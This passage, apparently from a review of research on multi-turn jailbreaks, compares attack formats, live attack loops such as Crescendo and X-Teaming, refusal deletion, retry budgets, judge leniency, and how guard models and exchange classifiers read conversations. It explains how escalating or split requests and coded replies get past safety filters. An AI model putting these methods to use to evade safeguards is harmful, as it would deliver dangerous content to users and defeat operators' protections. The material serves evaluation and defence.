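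The replay also does not measure the effect of format, because every model received the dialogues with role labels rather than flattened into one message. GPT-5 might have complied just as often with one long message. The two Claude models refused outright in 26 and 25 of the 40 cases, compared with 4 for GPT-5. The Claude models may have recognised the harmful request or noticed that the earlier replies were not their own. Only testing a flattened version or a plain request would help to distinguish these explanations. Newer models have since succeeded all five, so the gap between companies may have changed.

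### Does each extra turn help?

In MultiBreak, Song and colleagues grouped their scripts by length, from two to six turns, and compared each group with single prompts for the same requests. The scripts' advantage grew with the number of turns, as we would expect if spreading a request out helped in itself. In one of the categories where single prompts had done worst, the success rate of six-turn scripts was 44.8 points higher.

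This comparison mixes several effects. A separate attack generator, ADV-LLM, wrote the single prompts, so their content differs from the scripts'. The scripts had also already broken other models, while the single prompts had passed no equivalent test. Finally, selecting the categories with the lowest single-turn scores tends to produce some apparent improvement, because very low scores are often partly bad luck that a second measurement is unlikely to repeat.

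A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is more informative. Song and colleagues took 50 harmful requests unlike those in the benchmark and used their trained generators to turn them into new scripts, some longer than most of the scripts the generators were trained on.

| Target | Original request, one turn | Script of 2 to 6 turns | Script of 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
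| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The scripts succeeded more often on all three models, but by as little as 3 points on one. Going beyond six turns brought no consistent gain, and on Llama-3.1-8B the longer scripts did worse than the shorter ones. The 8.0% in the first column is only four successes out of 50 requests, so a few replies going differently by chance could change these results.

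Even this gain can't be credited to the turns alone, because the first column contains plain requests, while the scripts were written by models trained to write attacks. Nobody tested the scripts' text in a single message. The longer scripts were also further in meaning from the original request, with an average similarity of 0.783 compared with 0.832 for the shorter ones.

By contrast, the scripts in the finished benchmark succeeded on 27% to 83% of first attempts against the same three models, depending on the model and the judge. Most of the figures suggest that choosing successful scripts matters more than adding turns, but they are only roughly comparable because Song and colleagues do not name the judge for the new requests.

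### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who wrote the earlier replies. In Gibbs and colleagues' attacks, the target model wrote them, and its replies could show confusion or suspicion. In one printed example, Claude 3 Opus answered the opening message with an apology that it could find no word list. In ContextualJailbreak, the attacker wrote the replies and made them all cooperative. A role-labelled dialogue with invented replies is therefore a different attack from a request that a user actually spreads over several turns, though both count as multi-turn.

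The word "flattened" also covers two different formats. M2S keeps only the user's messages, while ContextualJailbreak's flattened version keeps the invented replies too. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) suggests that the text of a cooperative reply can influence a model even when the whole exchange has a user label. Its attack splits a harmful question into fragments for the target to reassemble, and it worked less well with all the fragments in one message than over real turns. It regained some effectiveness when the researchers wrote the single message as a dialogue and added typical replies from their real multi-turn runs.

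The way cases are selected can bias a comparison in either direction. In both ContextualJailbreak and M2S, selection favoured several turns, yet the single prompts in M2S did about as well, so a large general advantage for several turns seems unlikely. Gibbs and colleagues drew their cases from a dataset without first checking which ones worked, so the small average difference they found is the least affected by selection, though their sample is small and their task is unusual.

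The target's ability to follow the task also matters, and its effect may change as models improve. Some multi-turn attacks failed on GPT-3.5 only because it couldn't follow them. A stronger model can keep track of instructions scattered over a long conversation, so it lacks that protection, but it should also be better at recognizing what the instructions add up to. Gibbs and colleagues saw no sign that the asymmetry was shrinking in more capable models, but their newest model was GPT-4o, and none of the later comparisons measured comprehension separately.

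A fairer experiment would search for attacks in both the role-labelled and flattened formats with the same budget, then send every successful attack several times in each format. If attacks found in the role-labelled format lose 20 points when flattened, and attacks found in the flattened format lose 20 points when labels are added, the losses reflect selection, and the role-labelled format has no advantage of its own. Repeating the test with the same labels but neutral replies, such as "Acknowledged", would show how much success depends on the target appearing to have cooperated earlier.

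A red team that wants to find weaknesses rather than explain them can save requests and tokens by starting with the single-prompt version of each attack. That version takes one request, and the converted MHJ prompts averaged 1,096 tokens, compared with 2,732 for the full conversations. Attacks that fail as single prompts are still worth running over several turns, because some will work that way. The team's report should give the number of attacks that worked in each format and in both.

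## How do live multi-turn attacks work, and what do their success rates measure?

A live attacker writes each message after reading the target's last reply, so it can rephrase a request that the target has just refused. Published success rates for such attacks often exceed 90%. These rates depend on the attack's quality, but also on how many messages the attacker may send and who judges the replies.

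### The loop

*MT-JailBench* describes every live attack as the same four steps. If $x$ is the harmful goal, $\pi$ the attacker's general strategy and $H_{t-1}$ the conversation so far, then turn $t$ consists of

$$q_t \sim \mathcal{G}(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}), \qquad r_t \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, q_t)$$

$$e_t = \mathcal{E}(r_t, x), \qquad a_t = \mathcal{C}(H_t, e_t)$$

The generator $\mathcal{G}$, usually a language model, writes the message $q_t$ with the help of earlier scores $e_{<t}$. The target $\mathcal{M}$ replies, and the judge $\mathcal{E}$ scores the reply against the goal. The controller $\mathcal{C}$, a set of rules, then chooses an action $a_t$. It can continue, retry the turn with a reworded message, go back to an earlier turn $s$, or stop. Unless it stops, its choice also determines which history the target receives with the next message:

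$$H_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\} & \text{if it continues} \\ H_{t-1} & \text{if it retries} \\ H_s \text{ with } s < t-1 & \text{if it goes back further} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a developer has told the geography assistant never to name Australia's capital, and a tester wants to see whether it will. The tester's software asks for the capital, and the assistant declines. The judge gives the reply a low score, and the controller deletes both the question and the refusal. The generator still has a record of the refusal, so it next asks which city Parliament House is in. The assistant receives this as the first question of the conversation. If it answers "Canberra", the judge reports a success and the loop stops.

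The judge in this loop both steers the attack and, in many studies, produces the published success rate.

### Five attacks within the loop

Crescendo starts with a harmless question related to the goal and builds each later message on the target's own replies. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, tested how much the earlier turns matter with a three-message conversation about a swear word. With the same earlier turns, Llama-2-70B was 99.9% likely to begin its last reply with agreement when the final message called the word "it", but less than 1% likely when that message named the word. This is one mild example on a 2023 model, but it shows how a request can depend on the history for its meaning.

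*Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) takes its name from a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The attack prepares a series of requests, each slightly more harmful than the one before. If the target refuses, the attack either inserts an intermediate request or gets the target to revise its previous answer to better fit the request it was answering.

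Chain of Attack also prepares its messages in advance, but its controller measures how close each reply is in meaning to the goal. It compares each new reply with the previous one and with a reply the target gives without any history. The attack continues if the new reply is closer to the goal than both, goes back if it is farther from it than both, and otherwise retries.

ActorBreaker, from the same team as ActorAttack, builds a conversation around an "actor", a person or thing connected with the harmful subject. If the whole conversation fails, the attack starts again with another actor.

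*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that divides the work among four language models. One writes a set of plans, each with a persona, a setting and a route towards the goal. Another writes the messages, a third scores each of the target's replies from 1 to 5, and a fourth rewrites a message if the score drops. If a plan fails, the attack moves on to a new one.

Crescendo and X-Teaming therefore write every message during the conversation, while the other three follow a prepared series of messages and depart from it only when a reply goes badly.

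### Deleting the refusal

A refusal left in the chat history may make another more likely, and going back to an earlier turn removes it. This is easy through a developer interface, but not every chat product allows it. In their manual tests, Russinovich and colleagues edited the refused question in ChatGPT and Gemini, which allowed editing, and started a new conversation in products that didn't. A success rate that relies on deletion may therefore overstate the risk from users who can't edit their chats, although they can still start over and repeat the earlier turns.

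The attacker also needs to remember what it deleted. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, built an attack that deletes any exchange that fails to raise the judge's score but keeps a short note of what went wrong. They compared it with three altered versions, counting a request as broken if any of five runs succeeded:

| Version of the attack | Requests broken in five runs |
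|---|---|
| Deletes failures and keeps notes | 51.1% |
| Deletes failures and passes on the judge's explanation | 48.3% |
| Deletes failures and forgets them | 36.1% |
| Never deletes anything | 35.6% |

Deletion without memory did not help, presumably because the attacker kept repeating the same mistakes. The figures average results for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, both old models. A single model judged every reply.

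About half of the messages in the full attack were deleted. A red team that saves only the final conversation therefore loses roughly half of what the attacker sent and most of the refusals. Novikova and colleagues suggest that servers keep their own record of refused exchanges, which would remove the advantage an attacker gains by deleting them.

### Human attackers and a trained one

In 2024, Li and colleagues had human red teamers attack four hardened models for the MHJ dataset, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The red teamers found many weaknesses that the usual automated tests had missed. Their ASR exceeded 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. One defence, Cygnet, had withstood every attack in its developers' own paper, but the red teamers broke it on 70.4% of the requests. On the three open-source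 defences, they succeeded 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined.

The human and automated attacks in this comparison differed in several ways. The automated attacks were all single-turn, while 91.6% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn. Up to three people could also try each request. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the automated attack most like their own setup, because its code was not yet available.

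Later work automated much of this process. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports on automated Crescendo attacks against a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activations behind harmful output. The software could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times, and 54.2% of the attacks succeeded according to its automated judge. In earlier tests of the same defence, unfamiliar single-turn attacks had an average success rate of 3.8%. The researchers repeated five of the multi-turn attacks by hand because the automated judges did not always follow the study's definition of success.

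Multi-turn attacks can succeed more often as a conversation continues. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, DialTree, against only a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested it on 12 other targets, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, in conversations of up to five turns. The share of conversations with a fully harmful reply rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, then levelled off.

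Part of this rise may come from the accumulated conversation and part from having more attempts, since each turn is another chance to find wording that works. The turn-by-turn figures don't show how much each contributes. When Guo and colleagues trained attackers for conversations of different lengths, success rose up to five turns but dipped slightly at seven.

### How much do retries add?

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding each time someone runs it. If the attacker may run it $k$ times and one success is enough, the expected success rate is

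$$\text{ASR}_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each run independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance of at least one success is 10% after one run, 41% after five, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. The increase comes only from the number of runs, since neither the attack nor the target changes.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that every request has the same chance of working. Suppose instead that an attack always works on 10 of 100 requests and never works on the other 90. Its success rate is again 10% after one run, but it is still 10% after twenty. Real attacks fall between these extremes.

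Russinovich and colleagues (2024) ran each attack ten times on 50 requests, and their results for GPT-4 show the difference. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single message, the Contextual Interaction Attack prepares a series of questions, and many-shot jailbreaking uses the long run of false exchanges described earlier.

| Attack on GPT-4 | Average over ten runs | At least one success in ten | Formula's prediction |
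|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98.0% | 99.97% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76.0% | 99.4% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86.0% | 99.0% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82.0% | 98.8% |

PAIR had a higher average success rate than many-shot jailbreaking and the Contextual Interaction Attack, but over ten runs it broke fewer different requests because its successes were more concentrated on the same ones. The average is more useful to a tester who wants to know what a typical attempt achieves, while the share of requests broken at least once is more useful to one worried about a persistent attacker.

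Adding plans can raise an attack's success rate about as much as retrying it would. Against a Llama-3-8B model with safety training for multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming succeeded on 70.7% of requests with ten plans and 97.6% with forty. If each set of ten plans were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, forty plans would succeed on $1 - (1 - 0.707)^4$, or 99.3%, of requests. The two measured rates match a set of only 41 requests, so 97.6% means one failure.

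Rahman and colleagues report similar success rates on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (96.2%) and GPT-4o (94.3%), but the attacker had a much larger budget for Claude. For each request, it had ten plans of up to seven turns against GPT-4o, or at most 70 turns. Against Claude it had fifty plans of up to ten turns, or at most 500 turns, before counting any rewritten messages. The similar rates therefore don't mean that the models were equally easy to break.

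Success also seems to depend on how an attacker uses its retries, not just how many it gets. Novikova and colleagues limited every attack to 20 messages per run, including deleted ones. On HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, their attack succeeded 24.4% of the time with a single run, while the best rival attack reached 15.6% with five. A version of their attack that kept no memory of its failures had the same retry budget as the full version but scored 15 percentage points lower.

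### Five attacks under the same rules

*MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, separates the effects of the attacks from those of their budgets and judges. It rebuilt the five attacks in one framework and ran them on 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. The same model, Qwen-2.5-32B, wrote the attackers' messages in all five.

Under the generous budget, each attack used settings based on its original paper and was limited to five turns per conversation and 50 total exchanges with the target. X-Teaming could try ten plans and ActorBreaker five actors. The limited budget also allowed five turns, but only ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

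The researchers also scored the results first with the judge assigned to each attack, then by requiring three judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

| Attack | Generous budget, assigned judge | Limited budget, assigned judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
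| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

In the first column, Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo, which comes last. In the last column, Crescendo is second and Chain of Attack third, while Foot-in-the-Door drops from second place to last. The gap between the best and worst attacks shrinks from 57 points to about 18. Crescendo came first on the other three targets under the strict conditions, scoring 67.3% on GPT-4o compared with 59.8% for X-Teaming.

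The attacks differed in how much their success rates depended on the budget and the judge. With the limited budget, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8% because it could no longer switch plans, and ActorBreaker lost its extra actors. The larger budget made little difference to Foot-in-the-Door, but the choice of judge mattered a lot. Its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree.

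Some of that drop comes from how the judges define success. The instructions for Chain of Attack's judge include an example of a success in which the reply opens with a refusal and then offers something related to the topic. The criteria for Foot-in-the-Door's judge require specific details but allow a warning. Chain of Attack's judge counted less than half as many successes in Foot-in-the-Door's results as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. A judge developed alongside an attack may overcount that attack's successes.

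Even so, 17.6% probably underestimates what Foot-in-the-Door can do. An attack normally stops once its own judge reports a success. If that judge is lenient, the attack may stop at a weak reply that the other judges later reject, when another turn might have produced a stronger one. A fairer test would have the strict judge decide when the attack stops. The three judges also aren't fully independent, since each is GPT-4o with different instructions.

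The smaller differences in the table may be noise. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate was 74.2% with the generous budget and 79.3% with the limited one, and it is hard to see why fewer retries would help. That five-point difference amounts to about eight of the 159 requests.

The researchers then swapped parts between attacks, starting from Crescendo with GPT-4o as the target. Replacing its message generator reduced success the most, while changes to rewriting and control had smaller effects. The two strongest generators, those of Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write messages during the conversation, which suggests that responding to the target's replies helps. But the researchers had to simplify some of the other generators to make them fit, for example by restricting ActorBreaker to one actor, so the comparison may understate how successful messages written in advance can be.

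An attack combining Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's rewriting and control did better than both originals on 19 of 21 targets. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Plain Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of requests against Sonnet and 21.4% against Haiku, while X-Teaming succeeded on 3.1% and 0.6%. A ranking of attacks on one target may therefore not hold on another, even with the same budget and judge.

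Attacks with the same name can differ between studies. For Crescendo on HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, *MT-JailBench* reports success rates of up to 79.3%, Rahman and colleagues report 46.0%, and Novikova and colleagues report 4.4% to 6.7% for a single run. The studies used different selections of requests and different judges, and the lowest results came from using a Mistral model from February 2024 as the attacker. A low success rate may be due to a weak attacker or a strong target.

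### How harmful does a reply have to be?

Even when three judges agree that a reply is harmful, it may not be usable. In *AMT-X* (July 2026), Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested this by applying two rules to the same attacks. The lenient rule required a reply to pass at least one of three checks: it was complete, it contained real values instead of placeholders, or it gave specific operational detail. The strict rule required all three.

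They attacked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, with one request from each of seven categories, for 42 attacks in total. They repeated the experiment three times.

| Run | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% (42 attacks) | 66.7% (28 attacks) |
| B | 97.6% (41 attacks) | 69.0% (29 attacks) |
| C | 97.6% (41 attacks) | 78.6% (33 attacks) |

Between a fifth and a third of the lenient successes failed at least one check. The strict rate is still high for models of this generation, but it varied by 12 points between runs with identical settings. One request cannot represent a whole category such as violent crime. The jurors were three fairly small models, one of which, Gemma 3 12B, was also a target. Shen and colleagues ran no other attack for comparison, so the results are better evidence about the scoring rule than about how their attack ranks.

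The gap can be much wider with other attacks. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted replies into full compliance, partial compliance, two kinds of refusal, and no usable response. Its strict rate counts only full compliance, while its lenient rate also counts partial compliance. It used 200 harmful requests and allowed ten turns per attack.

| Target | Plain request, strict / lenient | Crescendo, strict / lenient | PAIR, strict / lenient |
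|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% / 4.0% | 13% / 49% | 46% / 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% / 6.5% | 27% / 83% | 67% / 95% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% / 3.5% | 28% / 73% | 83% / 99% |

Crescendo mostly extracted partial answers, so its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the same conversations is 13% if only complete answers count and 49% if partial answers count too. PAIR's successes were more often complete than Crescendo's.

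PAIR's results also suggest that feedback and retries can contribute a lot to an attack's success, even when the target sees no earlier messages. PAIR sends each rewritten message to the target in a new conversation, and the attacker learns from the judge's score after every attempt. It did better than Crescendo on all six of the study's targets, under both rules.

But the result depends on which model writes the attacks. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker on 50 of the requests, Crescendo's average strict rate rose from 25% to 69%, and PAIR's rose from 69% to 83%.

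A stricter rule is not necessarily more accurate. On 190 replies, GPT-4o judged 12.1% to be fully compliant and GPT-5.2 only 4.7%. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as their judge, but in a validation sample, human annotators agreed with only 58% of its "fully compliant" labels. The annotators also often disagreed with each other about this category, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed somewhat better, at 0.69, on whether a reply was at least partly compliant. Reporting the rates of both full and at least partial compliance therefore shows how much of the result depends on a the boundary between them, which people also find hard to draw.

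### Scoring any reply or only the last

A judge can score every reply in a conversation or, as in the M2S comparison, only the last. Both rules give the same result in a live attack that stops at the first success, because the harmful reply is also the last. If the conversation continues, as it does with a recorded script or an attacker that never checks for success, the target may later refuse, and only a judge who scores every reply would count the attack as a success.

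The DialTree results probably reflect this difference. The share of conversations with a harmful reply at a given turn levelled off at about 60%, but the attacker's overall success rate across the 12 targets was 81.5%. These figures are consistent if some conversations contained a harmful reply at one turn and a harmless one at the next. Guo and colleagues rewarded the attacker for success at any turn, so its training did not favour conversations that ended with a harmful reply.

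Counting an attack as successful if any reply is judged harmful gives the target more chances to fail, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, as with TemplateFuzz's best-of-five scores. MT-JailBench's two budgets allow ten and fifty exchanges. If a judge wrongly labelled 2% of harmless replies as harmful and its errors were independent, a target that never gives a harmful reply would appear to fail about 18% of the time over ten replies and 64% over fifty. A larger budget can therefore increase both real and false successes.

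Both rules can also miss harm that is spread across several replies. If a target gives one step of a dangerous procedure in each of five replies, every reply may look harmless alone. MUSE's judge receives only the current reply and the goal, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect this kind of harm. A judge could instead score the whole history, replacing $\mathcal{E}(r_t, x)$ in the loop with $\mathcal{E}(H_t, x)$. It should then also receive any deleted exchanges, because the attacker received those replies even though they are missing from the final message list.

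Scoring only the last reply is usually the wrong way to measure harm, because a user who gets a dangerous answer in the third turn still has it after the target refuses in the fifth. It makes sense when a test is meant to measure whether the target recovers after a mistake.

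## Do safety filters read the whole conversation?

The safety filters that companies run alongside their chat models can miss harm spread over several replies, just as a judge that scores one reply at a time can. Most of these filters are guard models, which are separate and often smaller models that classify text as safe or unsafe. What a guard model can catch depends on how much of the conversation the application passes to it.

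The harmless code from the cipher experiments of Gibbs and colleagues, in which "build an interesting birdhouse" means "write an academic paper", shows why it matters whether a filter reads the whole conversation. Suppose a school uses a filter to stop students from having a chatbot write their papers. A student sends the code's three word pairs in separate messages, then asks the chatbot to build an interesting birdhouse. The four messages amount to a request for an academic paper only when read together, so a filter that checks them one by one has little reason to block any of them. If the chatbot answers in the same code, its reply looks like advice on birdhouses.

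### What a guard model receives

With $q_t$ for the latest user message, $r_t$ for the reply and $H_t$ for the whole conversation up to that point, an application can give a guard model $g$ any of these inputs:

| Input | In symbols | What the school's filter would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Latest user message | $g(q_t)$ | A request to build a birdhouse |
| Latest exchange | $g(q_t, r_t)$ | The request and a reply in the same code |
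| The user's messages so far | $g(q_1, \ldots, q_t)$ | The code and the request, but no replies |
| Full transcript | $g(H_t)$ | The code, the request and every reply |

An attack transcript is untrusted text, and a prompt injection in it can manipulate a guard model, just as it can any other language model. The protocol in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) therefore puts the conversation between unique delimiter tags and instructs the classifier to treat everything inside them as data. The classifier returns one label for intent and one for content, and the conversation counts as a violation if either is positive.

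A filter meant to read the whole conversation may receive only part of it. The detector in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) accepts at most 512 tokens, so its developers cut longer conversations to that length. The human attacks in MHJ, including the replies, average more than five times that limit.

### Filters with and without the history

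In 2024, Gibbs and colleagues tested two filters on their ciphered attacks: NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, and a simpler judge of their own. They ran each filter on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without the conversation history, and one flagged message was enough to block a conversation. As controls, they put harmless requests into the same cipher, including some with alarming words, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse.

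The first three columns of figures give the true positive rate, the share of attacks that the filter blocked. The last two give the false positive rate on the controls.

| Filter | Several turns, with history | Several turns, no history | One message | Harmless controls | Harmless, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 37.8% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 48.2% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
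| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

NeMo's perfect score with GPT-4 isn't useful, because it also blocked nearly every harmless conversation. The judge with GPT-4 did far better, but it still blocked over a third of the harmless requests that contained alarming words. With GPT-3.5, both filters caught fewer attacks when they had the history. Gibbs and colleagues don't say which history setting produced the false positives, so their results can't show whether the history at least reduced them.

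The data are also a poor test of whether a filter can piece together a request spread over several messages. Each word pair includes the original word in plain English, so a harmful word appears almost alone in a short message, where a filter can react to it without understanding the request. That may be why the GPT-4 judge caught every attack spread over several turns but missed 14.1% of the same attacks sent in one message. Gibbs and colleagues also suspect that the filters relied on harmful-looking words.

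In a newer test on the same data, including the conversation history improved one of two detectors. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained a small text encoder to place harmful and harmless inputs far apart, then classified each new input by which group it was closer to. When this detector read only the current message, it wrongly blocked 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of attacks. With the user's earlier messages included, the figures fell to 22.0% and 4.2%. A second classifier, built on the same encoder, flagged every conversation in both settings. Qiu and Li had set both detectors' thresholds on complete prompts, which an accumulated history resembles more than a lone word pair does. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more familiar input rather than better understanding of the conversation.

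### A guard trained on one format

M2S, which rewrites the MHJ conversations as single prompts, gives a more natural comparison, because people wrote those attacks in ordinary language. Ha and colleagues ran the original conversations and the rewritten prompts through Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model. It passed 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% of the bulleted lists and 58.5% each of the numbered and Python lists. At least one of the three list versions passed in 71.0% of cases, so Ha and colleagues' conclusion that single prompts evade guard models better holds only when the attacker can try all three. The test had no harmless controls, so it can't show whether Llama Guard flagged the lists for their content or their format.

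In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) used the method for defence, training guard models to read conversations as lists of user messages. The results varied widely with the layout. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of attacks in a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks when Kim trained and tested it on bulleted lists, but 33.6% with numbered lists and 54.9% with full conversations. Llama Guard caught 75.1% with full conversations but about 24% with either kind of list. These figures count only attacks caught, so a guard that flags nearly everything would also score well. Kim acknowledges that, because the lists leave out the assistant's replies, a guard that reads them can't detect when the target model has begun to comply.

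In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a guard trained on one kind of input works on others. They presented each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, a reply, a multi-turn conversation, a log of an agent's actions and a log of several agents working together. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model to classify all of these, represent different versions of the same case similarly, and be less confident where its answers on those versions were unreliable.

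The tests used agent logs in a new layout (ATBench) and two sets of cases in which the guard had to apply a policy supplied with the input. The scores are F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged cases that are really unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe cases flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
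| Qwen3Guard-4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

The original 0.6B guard scored between 66 and 86 on ordinary prompts and replies, so its sharp drop on agent logs was not due to general weakness. A larger version of the same guard did no better on agent logs. PolicyGuard did extremely well on tests of policy violations, its specialty, but was nearly useless on ATBench.

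UniGuard gained 45 points on average over the model it started from. Training on the varied formats without the two extra objectives gave about 32 of those points. But some of the gain may have little to do with format, because a supplied policy also changes what counts as a violation.

### Finding every broken rule in a long chat

A guard model can receive the full transcript and still misread it. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 conversations averaging 12.8 turns and gave models each one with a written policy. The model had to name every rule the conversation broke, five to seven on average. The easiest version had about 16 rules that applied independently. A harder version had about 29, some of which created exceptions or extra conditions for others. The hardest had about 33, expressed in invented terms.

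| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores are strict because they count only cases with a perfect answer. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's first two scores would both mean about 96% accuracy per rule, and its third about 94%. A filter that only has to decide whether to block would need much less than a perfect answer. Checking one rule at a time raised the guard model's score in the middle column from 2.0% to 42.3%, so its main difficulty was handling the whole policy at once. This method takes much more computation because each rule needs a separate check.

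Some errors came from losing track of who said what. GPT-5.5 sometimes concluded that the chatbot endorsed a claim when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had denied it. It also refused to classify 7.9% of cases overall. Zhang and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores, but the operator of a real filter has to decide whether to let those conversations through. *SafePyramid* doesn't compare short and long versions of the same conversation, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

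### Judging a reply together with its context

Anthropic's earlier filter system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate classifiers to check the user's input and the model's output. Attackers got around it by scattering a request through a longer text, or by having the model answer in a code set up in the input. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that a coded reply that looks harmless alone is easier to recognise as harmful when read with that input.

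*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one "exchange" classifier. It first reads the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the preceding context available each time. In the school's case, the classifier would have the key to the code when the birdhouse advice began.

Paid red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and its answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, as measured by an automated score.

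| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap exchange classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but red-teamers found only 13 in the old system and two in the new one. At the old rate, their 226,000 queries to the new system would have turned up about four, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the classifiers largely determine how robust such a system is.

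The later versions save money by using a cheaper check on most traffic. In the last one, a linear probe on the protected model's activations checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. Anthropic's experiments compare checking the prompt and reply together against checking them separately. They don't vary how many earlier turns the classifier reads, so they are more direct evidence for judging a reply with its prompt than for reading a long history.

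### What reading everything costs

The computing cost grows quickly if a filter rereads the conversation after every turn. With $U$ tokens in each user message and $R$ in each reply, the total over $n$ turns is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} k(U + R) = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}(U + R)$$

Kim derives this count for training a guard on every stage of a conversation, and it also applies to a filter that rereads the whole conversation at each turn. With 100 tokens per message, such a filter reads 11,000 tokens over ten turns, compared with 2,000 if it reads only the latest exchange. Anthropic avoids much of this repeated work by reusing stored processing of the earlier text. Kim's lists reduce it by shortening the input, from 3,231 tokens per conversation to 173 in the Qwen3Guard tests.

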